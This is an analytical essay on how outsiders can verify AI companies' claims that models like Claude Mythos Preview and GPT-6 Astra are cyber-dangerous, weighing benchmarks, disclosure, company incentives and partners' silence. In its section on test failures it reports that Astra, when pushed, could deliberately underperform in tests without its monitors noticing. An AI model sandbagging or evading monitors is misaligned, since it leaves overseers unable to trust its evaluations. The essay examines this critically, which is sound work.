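# Checking AI companies' claims that a model is a serious security risk, and what named partners can reveal

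## What companies claim about dangerous models, and what it takes to check them

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new large language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public because it could find and attack software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar statement about its model Astra four months later. Such statements are hard to check because the alleged danger is the reason most sceptics cannot run the models themselves. They have to rely on other evidence: the developer's figures, reports from organisations that did get access, patches, tests by outsiders, and actual attacks.

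### The April announcement

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, credited Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three cases. The first was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic attributed these skills to general coding and reasoning ability, and expected other developers' models to match them soon.

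Anthropic gave out access to the model through Project Glasswing, which had eleven outside launch partners: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's own list has twelve names because it includes Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement did not name them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days.

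The terms of access allowed only cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Mythos Preview. A footnote in the report states that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks. Under that policy, the company assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. So there was no published threshold for cyber capability that the model had crossed, and outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic measured such a crossing correctly.

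Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. In August it put a successor model into a security product, as it reported in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and on 6 October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), includes a simple example. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that other programs use to protect their connections and check who is at the other end. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software should prevent. The model then built an exploit, which is working code or steps that turn a vulnerability into an actual attack. An attacker could use this exploit to forge certificates, the digital credentials by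 which a browser recognises a bank's website, and a fake site would look genuine to the visitor.

The flaw now has a public identifier, CVE-2026-5194. A CVE can cover more than one bug, so the number of CVEs may differ from the number of bugs. Severity is a rating of how much harm a vulnerability could do, and the scale differs between projects. For the open-source code that Anthropic scanned, the model itself gave the first rating. During triage, Anthropic or an outside security firm then reproduced the flaw, reassessed its severity and checked whether a fix already existed.

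Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a "proof of concept" may show only that a bug is reachable. They write that the company was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to go beyond this and join the pieces into a complete attack.

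Most of the evidence stays private for a while because of coordinated disclosure, a reasonable practice in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. The public commonly learns the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In May, Anthropic was still withholding its full analysis of the wolfSSL flaw, although a patch existed. The company calls disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what models can do, which is fair, but it also means that newspapers report a claim well before the proof is public.

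As a stopgap, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of many unpatched findings. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. When the company later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April, but not that it describes a real flaw.

### Four claims in one announcement

The April announcement contains at least four claims: that the model found these flaws, that it does so better than other models, that attackers could cause serious harm with it, and that Anthropic should therefore restrict it. A reader can accept any of them without accepting the next.

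Outsiders began to check the findings the same day. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) looked for the OpenBSD bug. He found an entry dated 25 March on the project's errata page for a bug that let malformed network packets crash the system's core, and traced the fix to one new check in code that was up to 27 years old. The flaw was therefore real, old and fixed, but OpenBSD had filed it as a "reliability fix", which shows how differently two parties can describe the same bug.

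Maintainers can confirm that the bug is real, but the patch doesn't show who or what found it, or with how much help. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the model had found nearly all of the flaws described there "without any human steering", but used the phrase "minimal human steering" in the system card it published the same day. Complete records of the runs, including the prompts and failed attempts, would be enough to determine this, but Anthropic holds them.

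To show that its model is better than others, a company has to test every model on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget. Anthropic's April figures mostly compare Mythos Preview with the company's own earlier models. On the Firefox task, according to a passage that Willison quotes, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. That is a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier model, but it is little evidence of how Mythos Preview compares with competitors' models.

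A better comparison came in May from ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It tests each model on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a program scores the exploits with no human or AI judge. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached full code execution (the ability to run any program the attacker chooses) on 21 of the 41. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did so on two flaws with a proprietary set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. On a second benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was one of two models that could frequently break the Linux kernel, so its lead depends on the target. Anyone with access to all the models can repeat such tests, but in April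 very few people outside Anthropic had that access.

The claim that a model could cause serious harm goes further than either of these. The Firefox test ran without the browser's process sandbox, which stops a compromised tab from reaching the rest of the machine. The simulated company networks in the system card, which outside testers supplied, had no active defences and little monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute also ran simulations of this kind. Settling the claim would require testing the model against systems that people are defending and measuring how much it helps attackers beyond the tools they already have. Outside evaluators can do part of that testing. Measuring the help to attackers would require information from incident responders, intelligence agencies and the victims of attacks, and much of what they know is not public.

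Whether a company should restrict a model is a judgement about trade-offs and timing that testing the model can't settle. It depends on how soon rivals will catch up (Cheng and colleagues expected 6 to 12 months), how many flaws defenders can fix in the meantime, whether safeguards can block misuse, and what the excluded defenders lose. Developers hold the safeguard results, maintainers know how fast they can patch, and competitors know what they are developing, so nobody has all the relevant information. Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, but he also remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. OpenAI responded differently to comparable findings. In September it declared that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber risk level, then released the model broadly two days later, withholding only the advanced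 security functions.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Suppose a model completes some task with probability *p(h)*, where the set-up *h* covers the prompts, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, tests its guesses and filters its reports. The danger depends on the highest *p(h)* that anyone could reach. A test measures *p* for one set-up, so it gives a lower bound on that maximum. More tests can raise the lower bound, but they do not establish an upper bound, because somebody may still think of a better set-up.

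*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this argument and gives an example. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The original testers had done less elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model to show the most it can do.

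Mythos Preview's failures call for the same caution. The model fell short in outside testers' simulated attack on industrial control systems, and in another test it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. Anthropic described the outside results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since performance was still rising when the runs hit their limit on text length. A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in these trials, so the result is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted, but it does make low scores less reassuring.

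Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do. If they are, their failure to find a dangerous capability is some evidence that attackers would fail too. That evidence is stronger if the evaluators can work with a version that has had no safety training, or train the model further for the dangerous task, and if nobody steals the model in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations come close to meeting this standard. The weight a failure deserves therefore depends on how hard the testers tried.

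A model's successes in tests also need to be interpreted with some care. Others must be able to reproduce them, and the model must not have seen the answer during training. Even then, a success establishes only the ability shown under the test's conditions, so a model that achieves full code execution in V8 has not shown that it can break into a bank.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI was applying a written threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on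 hardened targets given only a general goal. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the lower level, High, and during development as well for Critical models.

This was a precautionary designation, a decision to treat a model as dangerous because the developer cannot rule out the danger. The statement "We cannot rule out that Astra can do this" describes how much OpenAI knows rather than what Astra can do. A poor test score does not refute it, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities. Weak testing even makes the statement easier to make truthfully, since a company that has tested little can rule out little.

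A company can easily use the phrase, so its weight depends on the findings behind it and on what the company gives up because of it. In August, OpenAI cited strong preliminary evaluations and expert assessments but published no scores, and it named no result that would have led it to drop the designation. It did pause internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls, and it told reporters that it would slow development until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). To contest the designation, a critic would have to show that OpenAI already had good grounds for excluding the danger, and OpenAI holds the evidence needed to show that.

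The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of such a decision, with figures. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how and compared the results with thresholds based on expert performance. Astra passed three. On the fourth, in which models repair faulty lab protocols, it scored 41% against a threshold of 54%. One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI scores refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the experts' 80%, but its score rose to 90% because OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model that declines to help. OpenAI still treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and acknowledges that later laboratory studies may lead it to revise that classification.

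In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from precaution to a positive claim about its model. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was citing "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote that it now believed Astra did, and it backed the claim with demonstrations. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, OpenAI built a fresh set of 20 from more recently disclosed V8 bugs. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

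These are impressive results, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the published examples cover only a JavaScript engine, one browser and one operating system. Outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI's word that the results extend to "many" systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, offers some support. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 140 unsolved challenges do not count against the designation, for the reasons above. OpenAI also said that it was reporting the two new V8 flaws to the maintainers. Once patches are out, anyone can look for them, as Willison did with OpenBSD. The browser and operating system results will be harder to follow up because OpenAI did not name either product.

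## Why a company might overstate or understate a danger

Outsiders have to take much of the evidence about Mythos Preview and Astra on trust, so the developers' incentives matter. They have reasons both to exaggerate a danger and to play it down. Public documents often show that a company stood to gain, but rarely that this changed what it wrote about a model.

### What a company gains from a warning

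Warnings bring attention, and Mythos Preview had plenty before Anthropic announced anything. On 26 March, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company had left drafts of a blog post in a publicly searchable data store. In them, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The store also held plans for a retreat at an English manor house, where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan describes the retreat as part of a drive to sell to big corporate customers, so there is documentary evidence that Anthropic wanted to impress them. But the drafts are poor evidence of what Anthropic believed in private, because it was writing them for publication.

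A company may also overstate a danger to impress investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. In April, the security blog Flying Penguin had linked Anthropic's earlier announcement to preparations for a listing at a valuation of about $380 billion, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea in *Anthropic* (2026). The filing confirms that Anthropic had investors to impress, but the claim that it wrote the warning for them is an inference.

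A company might also cite danger to hide that it can't afford to offer a model widely. There is better evidence for this motive than for most of the others. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the leaked drafts that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it wanted to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic therefore had both a commercial and a security reason to wait, and outsiders can't tell how long it would have waited if the model had been cheap to run.

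Influence on regulation is harder to assess. Flying Penguin called Project Glasswing disguised regulatory capture, in which a company obtains rules that favour it over competitors. Strict rules could help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, compete with developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had signed a letter with dozens of others in the dispute over open models, while Anthropic had not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open models and described less capable ones as "a public good". He also argued for tighter controls on whatever could make powerful models dangerous, including exports of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

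David Sacks, then a White House adviser, had earlier accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Amodei answered that the company had backed the California safety bill SB 53 only once the bill exempted all but the biggest AI developers, 404 Media reported. That exemption spares most of Anthropic's smaller competitors, which complicates the charge that Anthropic inflated the danger of Mythos Preview to get the rules it wanted. Anthropic's lobbying is on record, but no document shows that it did this.

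Two more motives are mostly inferred. Warnings about hacking could help sell security tools, and Anthropic put a Mythos-class model into a security product in August, but this doesn't show that it had the product in mind in April. A reputation for responsibility could also attract customers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued in February that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Her interpretation of the company's conduct may be right, but nobody has published figures on how much business the reputation brings in.

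### What a company gains from reassurance

A company that admits a danger may have to pay for more safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models that OpenAI rates High or Critical, and Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protection against misuse and theft once a model reached a level called ASL-3. These rules are public, so the incentive is visible: a company saves money and time if it finds that its model falls below the threshold. A company can also change its rules. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before it had to meet it, so that the standard no longer covered many insiders. This shows that the requirements were burdensome enough for Anthropic to change them, though not that it skewed a test result.

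Announcing a release date can also push a company to understate a danger. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 28 May Anthropic cited "swift progress" on safeguards and promised to release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks. The promise gave Anthropic a reason to find the safeguards good enough, but to say that this affected its judgement is again an inference.

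There is less evidence that concerns about liability or regulation lead companies to understate a danger. If a company writes that its model is dangerous, victims could use that record in court, so its lawyers may prefer milder wording. This is plausible, but it is a guess. The magazine Worth reported that a political group had raised about $125 million to campaign for looser rules. That shows that some people in the industry fear regulation, but not that any developer softened a safety report for that reason.

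The most detailed evidence of unsupported reassurance comes from *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), which examined safety test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies were then mostly claiming that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and Stein-Perlman found that they seldom explained how the results supported this. OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but did not say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4, even though it reported "generally higher performance" on three simulated networks than an earlier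 model that had already passed two of them.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' tests failed to draw out their models' full abilities. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but had scored 0.51 when the outside evaluator METR did. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

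He calls his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked. They don't establish a motive, since a rushed test also produces low scores. A company's conclusion can be right even when its evidence is poor. He thinks that the model in Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tests did lack dangerous cyber abilities, although Meta's set-up was too weak to show it.

By late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their argument. They all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and they now relied on safeguards, chiefly filters on what the model answers and security against theft of the model. Stein-Perlman's criticism of the biology claims therefore applies to the reports of mid-2025 rather than those of 2026. A company that relies on safeguards can admit to a dangerous ability, or even advertise it, but it has more reason to exaggerate how well the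 safeguards work.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that to judge a company's claim about how dangerous its model is, readers need test results from before and after safeguards are added. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, each answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have seemed equally risky to someone who saw only their scores on the original questions.

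### What free statements can tell a listener

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who makes a statement and a receiver who then takes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. This range can be narrower when the two sides want similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but the receiver learns nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

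Suppose, for example, that the danger *θ* of a model is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants to estimate *θ* accurately, while the company wants the public's estimate to be *θ + b*, where *b* is the company's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the estimate it wants. If *b* is 0.1, the company can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the public responds with an estimate of 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model has a danger of exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two statements. With a finer scale, some companies would gain by claiming a higher category than the true one, and the public would stop believing their claims. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the public can learn nothing from what the company says.

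When everybody knows that the company likes to exaggerate, the danger could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1 after a warning, but only from 0 to 0.3 after a reassurance. If the company would rather sound safe, with *b* at −0.1, the boundary moves to 0.7 and the warning becomes more precise than the reassurance. A statement against the speaker's interest therefore deserves more attention. With Anthropic and OpenAI, it is often unclear whether the company would benefit from overstating or understating the danger.

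Lying also carries some risk for developers. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to statements that the sender cannot falsify, with lies that carry some penalty in between. A developer that invents findings risks legal penalties, and embarrassment when no patches appear.

### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a seller who may keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can check every statement for free. In his example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller states that it contains at least six, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.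 In general, buyers assume the lowest quality consistent with what the seller discloses, so the seller does best to reveal the truth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

This result depends on several assumptions, most of which fail for Mythos Preview. If they held, every gap in Anthropic's evidence would count against the company.

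Outsiders would have to be able to check the claims easily. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is hard to verify because "best" is so vague. Anthropic's claim that its model outperforms all but the most skilled people is similarly vague, and in April most outsiders couldn't test it because they had no access to the model.

Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two further assumptions, that disclosure costs nothing and that the seller always has the information and is known to have it. But publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep quiet. Developers also don't know everything their models can do. *Certification Design with Common Values*, a paper on quality labels, summarises the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers are uninformed, those with bad news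 can stay silent and pass for uninformed. When OpenAI published no scores for Astra in early August, readers could not tell whether the scores were weak or the testing was unfinished.

Milgrom's buyer must also be able to notice when the seller has left something out. Readers of a system card see the tests that the company chose to report, but they have no list of all the tests it ran. The apple seller always wants buyers to expect more apples, whereas an AI company may want its model to look powerful to customers and safe to regulators, so a reader who wants to assume the worst must first decide whether that means a weak model or a dangerous one.

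Firms often fail to disclose even in simpler markets. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades. If Grossman's result held there, all but the dirtiest restaurants would have revealed their hygiene standards voluntarily.

### Is withholding a model a costly signal?

An action can be more convincing than a statement if someone who was bluffing would lose too much by taking it. The standard example, which Milgrom cites, is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. In it, talented workers get more education because it is less of a burden for them, so employers can treat education as a sign of talent. If it were equally easy for everyone, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing from it.

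The same test applies to a withheld model. Let *B* be what a company gains when people believe its model is dangerous, *C*<sub>D</sub> the net cost of withholding a dangerous model, and *C*<sub>O</sub> the net cost of withholding an ordinary one. Withholding distinguishes the two cases only if *C*<sub>D</sub> < *B* < *C*<sub>O</sub>. This could well happen, because withholding either model loses sales, but withholding a dangerous one also avoids attacks, lawsuits and disgrace.

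Project Glasswing weakened the signal because Anthropic gave up less. Its partners could use the model and paid for it after their credits ran out. An expert interviewed by Global News guessed, without offering evidence, that partners would also want to keep the technology from others. If so, Anthropic could sell exclusivity too. The leaked drafts matter more because if the model was too expensive to offer to everyone, Anthropic would have lost little by withholding it, even if it had been harmless. *C*<sub>O</sub> may then have been lower than *B*, and bluffing would have been worthwhile.

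The restriction was also short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking, which is consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it had been waiting for them, but the delay is equally consistent with a company needing time to cut its running costs.

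The safeguards lost Anthropic some goodwill. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic at first made the model perform worse on AI research without telling users. After angry reactions, it began refusing such requests or passing them to a weaker model, and telling users when it did. Annoying paying customers hurts Anthropic, although limiting AI research may also slow down its competitors.

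So Anthropic's restriction was a fairly weak signal. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra was probably a stronger one relative to how long it lasted, because no partner pays for work that has stopped. But OpenAI has not published what the pause cost.

### The marketing charge

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, responded the day after Anthropic's announcement with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (Marcus, 2026). He objected that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified set-up, and that the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones. He wrote that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". He was right that sandboxing was off in the Firefox test. He also conceded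 that the demonstration was a proof of concept and a reason to improve regulation and technical defences, so he was disputing how large and urgent the danger was claimed to be.

According to the AI Now Institute's list of her press comments, Khlaaf told NBC News on 8 April that Anthropic had left out many details that others would need to verify its claims. On 12 April she told The Observer that the company gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real). In a passage from The Observer that the institute quotes, she also said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image, because the company could present the lack of independent evaluation as a public service.

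By Grossman's reasoning, the missing false-positive rate counts somewhat against Anthropic's claims. A company can publish that rate without helping attackers, so leaving it out is harder to justify than withholding details of an unpatched flaw. In April the omission was still only weak evidence, because checking flaws takes time and Anthropic may not yet have had a reliable number.

In a statement from August that Willison quotes, Amodei denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI, and doubted that "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would win back trust. He was answering people who think the warnings do harm. The fact that some people hold this view suggests that frightening the public is not obviously good marketing.

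A better reply is that Anthropic exposed itself to contradiction. It gave the model to Google, which sells competing models, and it described bugs whose fixes outsiders could look up. Faking the findings would have been a foolish risk, though partners have their own interests and may not speak up. This argument is good support for the claim that the flaws were real, but much weaker support for the claim that the model was far ahead of existing tools, the point on which Khlaaf had asked for a comparison.

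Anthropic could also have been wrong without trying to mislead anyone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the affair as "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX's *‘Mythos Drama’* (2026). People who have spent months building a model may well overrate it, and they would sound as sincere as people who had judged it correctly.

None of these motives makes the claim false. Suppose a company would announce a danger with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The announcement multiplies the odds of a real danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 60%. If the company would announce a danger either way, the reader should stay at 50%. The reader should move below 50% only if they think companies are more likely to announce a danger when there is none than when there is one.

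## When a partner's word, or silence, is evidence

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that were in a position to embarrass it. Forrester, a research firm, drew on this in *The 10 Consequences Nobody’s Writing About Yet* (2026). It answered the charge of marketing hype by noting that Anthropic had backed up its assertions with evidence, "as did its partners". A bolder version of the argument relies on what the partners have not done:

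1. Partners can test Anthropic's claim.
2. If the claim were false, they would notice.
3. Some of those who noticed would say so in public.
4. No partner has said so.
5. Therefore the claim is probably true.

People reason this way whenever they trust a product because thousands of buyers have not complained. This reasoning works badly when few buyers could spot the fault, or when buyers have signed agreements that stop them from complaining.

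### What partners can see

Anthropic expected its partners to search their own code for flaws, probe compiled programs, secure devices and stage attacks on their own systems. Many had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so they were well placed to check whether it finds real flaws. Apple, Google and Microsoft make most of the operating systems and browsers in which Anthropic claimed to have found serious flaws, so they would know if they had received no credible reports of those flaws.

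Partners are less able to judge whether Mythos Preview is far ahead of other models. A large company could compare them, but it joined the programme to fix bugs. If Mythos Preview finds 50 flaws in its product, the company has little practical need to know whether a cheaper model would have found 40. Partners also can't see how much the model would help criminals, although they can watch it attack their own systems.

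Exaggeration is also a matter of degree. A partner can find the model useful and still think Anthropic oversold it, and customers rarely correct a supplier's exaggerations in public. Partners' silence is therefore most useful as evidence that Anthropic didn't fabricate its claims, but hardly anyone had alleged that it did.

The premise that no partner has spoken up is hard to verify. Anthropic left most of its April partners unnamed, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. If an engineer at an unnamed partner criticises the model without mentioning their access to it, readers will take the engineer for an outsider. At least one partner has spoken publicly. Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* lists a report by the internet company Cloudflare on what it learned from the model.

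### How much silence is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose there are twelve partners, roughly the number at launch, and a reader thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or inflated. If it is inflated, each partner publicly contradicts it with probability *q*, independently of the others. If it is true, they all stay silent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

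An inflated claim then meets with complete silence with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>12</sup>, and a true claim with probability 1. After hearing nothing, the reader should believe that the claim is inflated with probability

(1 − *q*)<sup>12</sup> / [1 + (1 − *q*)<sup>12</sup>].

The more outspoken the partners are, the more their silence suggests that a claim isn't inflated. If *q* is 0.05, the chance that all twelve keep quiet about an inflated claim is about 0.54, and their silence lowers the reader's probability that the claim is inflated from 50% to 35%. If *q* is 0.3, the chance that all twelve keep quiet is only 0.014, and the reader's probability falls from 50% to about 1%.

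The calculation assumes that the partners decide independently, which is unlikely if they have all signed similar contracts. Let *c* be the probability that a common cause silences all of them, whatever they think of the model. The chance that all 12 stay silent about an inflated claim is then *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)<sup>12</sup>. The table gives the resulting probability that the claim is inflated.

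| Chance of a common cause (*c*) | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 1% |
| 10% | 37% | 10% |
| 50% | 44% | 34% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

With outspoken partners, even a 10% chance of a common cause raises the probability of inflation from about 1% to 10%. A 50% chance raises it to 34%, nearly the same as with twelve timid partners who decide independently. At that 50% chance, the probability of inflation cannot fall below a third, however many silent partners are added.

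The example also overstates the evidence from silence by assuming that no partner ever disputes a true claim. A partner that set the model up badly might dispute one in good faith. If each partner had a 2% chance of wrongly disputing a true claim, then with *q* = 0.05 and no common cause, silence would lower the probability of inflation only to 41%, rather than 35%.

### The confidentiality terms

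Project Glasswing's partners did have a shared reason to stay silent, at least for the first five weeks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), but that the agreements partners signed contained confidentiality protections. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that partners had asked for these protections because they were going to share sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Quartz (2026) reported that partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, and The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that they passed them to Anthropic rather than to other defenders.

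These reasons are understandable, and Anthropic may well have agreed to the terms as a favour, but the silence means the same thing whoever wanted the clause.

In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement. They could also choose to share findings, best practices, tools and code with other companies, regulators, software maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. Politicians had taken an interest by then. In a letter quoted by the business newsletter Tech Brew, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote: "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

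So the partners' silence between 7 April and mid-May is very weak evidence. Their silence since then is stronger evidence, but the newer permission still leaves some doubt, because Babu's list of what partners may share does not mention unfavourable comparisons with other models. A company's lawyers might hesitate over publishing one unless the agreement plainly allowed it.

### What a partner would lose by speaking

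Once the contract allows a partner to speak, *q* depends on what the partner would gain or lose by speaking. Most of the gain from correcting an inflated claim goes to the public, while the losses fall on the partner. *q* would probably be low even if the partners had no other connection with Anthropic, but many of them have one.

JPMorganChase invested in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February, which also included part of earlier commitments by Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Anthropic's announcement. Amazon and Google had bought stakes in previous years. Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and runs them partly on chips designed by Amazon and Google, as the business site Verdict reported. The table lists the main ties and interests of the eleven outside launch partners.

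| Launch partner | Ties and interests |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Resells Anthropic's models and supplies it with chips; its parent company has invested in Anthropic |
| Google | Resells Anthropic's models, supplies it with chips and has invested; also sells the competing Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Resells Anthropic's models and has invested; also a major shareholder in OpenAI |
| NVIDIA | Has invested in Anthropic; sells AI chips |
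| JPMorganChase | Has invested in Anthropic |
| Linux Foundation | Passed on $2.5 million in donations from Anthropic to open-source security projects |
| Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Sell security products |
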